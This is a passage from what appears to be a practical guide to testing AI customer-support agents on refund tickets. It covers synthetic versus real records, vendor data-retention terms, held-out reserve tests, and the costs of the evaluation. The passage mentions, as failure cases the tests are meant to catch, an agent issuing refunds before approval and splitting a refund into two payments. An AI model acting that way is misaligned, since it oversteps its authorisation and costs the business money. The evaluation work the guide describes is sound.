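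Replacing real records with invented ones keeps more of the task. The engineers give the customer a new name, address and order number, and use them consistently in the message, the order record and the payment system. They leave the $260 price and the cracked tank unchanged. But invented records tend to be too tidy. Real customers misspell their own email addresses and open second accounts, and the engineers should copy those faults into the invented records.

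Retention terms don't change the ticket, but they may rule out some candidates. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on data sent through its API, the connection that software uses to call its models, but it keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Customers can apply for zero data retention, under which OpenAI promises not to keep prompts or responses after processing them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists an exception for flagged images of possible child abuse. Zero retention also doesn't cover OpenAI's hosted evaluation tool, which keeps data until the customer deletes it. A retailer with zero retention for its live agent could therefore still have the same ticket stored in the evaluation tool.

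Anthropic also rules out training on business customers' content. But under its *Covered Models*, Anthropic keeps data from its most capable models, including Fable 5.2, for at least 30 days. Companies with sensitive data objected, and *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that Anthropic was backing away from the rule. The rule is still the default, but eligible customers can get a temporary exemption for their "internal business applications". The retailer should ask whether an agent that writes to shoppers counts as one. Anthropic is also introducing a system that lets companies keep the retained data in cloud storage they control.

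The supplier's rule may still apply when a company buys the model through a cloud platform. AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting for Amazon Bedrock, its service for running models, under which AWS stores no requests and shares none with the model's maker. For Fable 5, though, AWS has listed sharing data with the maker as the only permitted setting. Services that store traces add their own terms. In *AI Data Privacy*, DigitalOcean promises not to train general models on customers' traces, but the models that produced the responses remain subject to their own suppliers' rules. Optima's launch and product pages give no retention period for uploads, so the retailer should ask for one in the contract.

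Self-hosting, in which the retailer runs the models on its own servers, keeps real tickets inside the company if the grader and trace store run there too. But self-hosting works only for models with downloadable weights, so the retailer couldn't include Claude or GPT in the comparison. Response times may also differ from those of a hosted service.

The retailer can combine these methods by testing every candidate on tickets with invented records, then testing the finalists whose suppliers offer suitable terms on a few real tickets. If the finalists' pass rates on the two sets differ widely, the invented tickets are probably too tidy.

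### How a private test wears out

A private test can leak by accident. An engineer might paste a failing ticket and its correct outcome into a public bug report, or into a personal chatbot account that the company's contract doesn't cover. Someone might also include the answer in the agent's instructions as an example.

Even if nothing leaks, repeatedly tuning an agent against the same test can make its score misleading. Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 tickets, and engineers adjust its instructions until it passes 95, but it then passes only 84 of 100 new tickets of the same kinds. About four points of the 15-point gain are real improvement, and the other 11 come from fitting the agent to tickets the engineers had already seen.

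The usual protection is a reserve of tickets hidden from the engineers. With 200 tickets, the retailer could give the engineers 120 and leave 80 with someone outside the team, who runs only the finalists on them and reports only the overall pass rate. The engineers shouldn't see the traces or get a new score after every small change, or they would start tuning the agent to the reserve too. If a reserve ticket exposes a serious problem, such as an unapproved payment, the person holding the reserve should show the engineers that ticket and stop using it in the reserve. An outside service could hold the reserve and make it harder for the engineers to see, but the tickets would then leave the company.

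The reserve also needs regular replacement. Every three months, the retailer could swap 20 of the 80 tickets for recent ones and give the old ones to the engineers, replacing the whole reserve in a year. Waiting for proof that the old tickets no longer test the agent well would take too long. If the agent passes about 87% of tickets, its pass rates on 80 old tickets and 80 new ones have to differ by more than about 10 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

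### What an arena would cost the retailer

Suppose the retailer compares its current agent with four others, using 200 tickets and three runs of each. That makes 3,000 runs. The estimate below assumes $30 an hour for support staff and $80 for engineers, and takes the grading price from Optima's standard rate of $0.002 per criterion:

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing tickets | 200 at 10 minutes each | $1,000 |
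| Copies of the order, email and payment systems | 80 engineer hours | $6,400 |
| Model runs | 3,000 at 6 cents | $180 |
| Grading | 5 criteria per run | $30 |
| Expert labels to calibrate the grader | 3 supervisors, 100 replies each, 2 minutes a reply | $300 |
| Reading traces and reporting | 20 engineer hours | $1,600 |
| Total | | $9,510 |

The runs and the grading together make up about 2% of the total, and nearly all the rest is staff time. Optima's premium graders cost 10 cents per criterion for agents' work, which would raise the grading bill to $1,500. Later comparisons cost much less because the copied systems already exist, though engineers have to keep them up to date.

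An outside service would mainly reduce the labour. Optima adds nothing to the models' token prices, so the runs would cost about the same. If Optima halved the time spent preparing tickets and reading traces, the retailer would save $1,300. The retailer could save another $6,400 by not copying its systems, but the test would then cover only what the agent writes, so it would miss a refund split into two payments.

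Whether the arena pays for itself depends on what the retailer can save. At 10,000 refunds a month and 6 cents each, the model bill is $600. Even a tenfold cut would save only $540 a month, so the first comparison would take almost 18 months to repay, and prices would probably have changed long before then. Fewer failures are worth more. If a better agent gets five more refunds right in every 100, and each failure costs $3 to repair, the retailer saves $1,500 a month. But the test saves nothing if it only confirms the current choice:

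Months to repay = cost of the arena / (chance that the test changes the choice × monthly saving if it does)

If the arena has a 50% chance of changing the choice of agent, it pays for itself in about 13 months. A shop with 500 refunds a month would save only $75 a month from the same improvement, so a full arena would take more than ten years to pay for itself there, even if it were certain to change the shop's choice.

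That shop could run a much smaller test, trying its current agent and one alternative on 30 tickets. An engineer spends a day building a stand-in payment tool that records each requested refund and pays nothing, instead of copying every system. One supervisor reads all 60 results at five minutes each. The test costs about $944: $640 for the engineer, $300 for preparing the tickets and reading the results, and about $4 for the runs. The tickets should include a $180 refund, a $260 refund, a request that the supervisor refuses and a customer who asks for two payments of $130.

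Thirty tickets are too few to tell two good agents apart, since an agent with a perfect score could plausibly still have a failure rate of 10%. The test can still catch an agent that regularly issues refunds before asking for approval, and four such refunds of $260 each would cost the shop more than the whole test.
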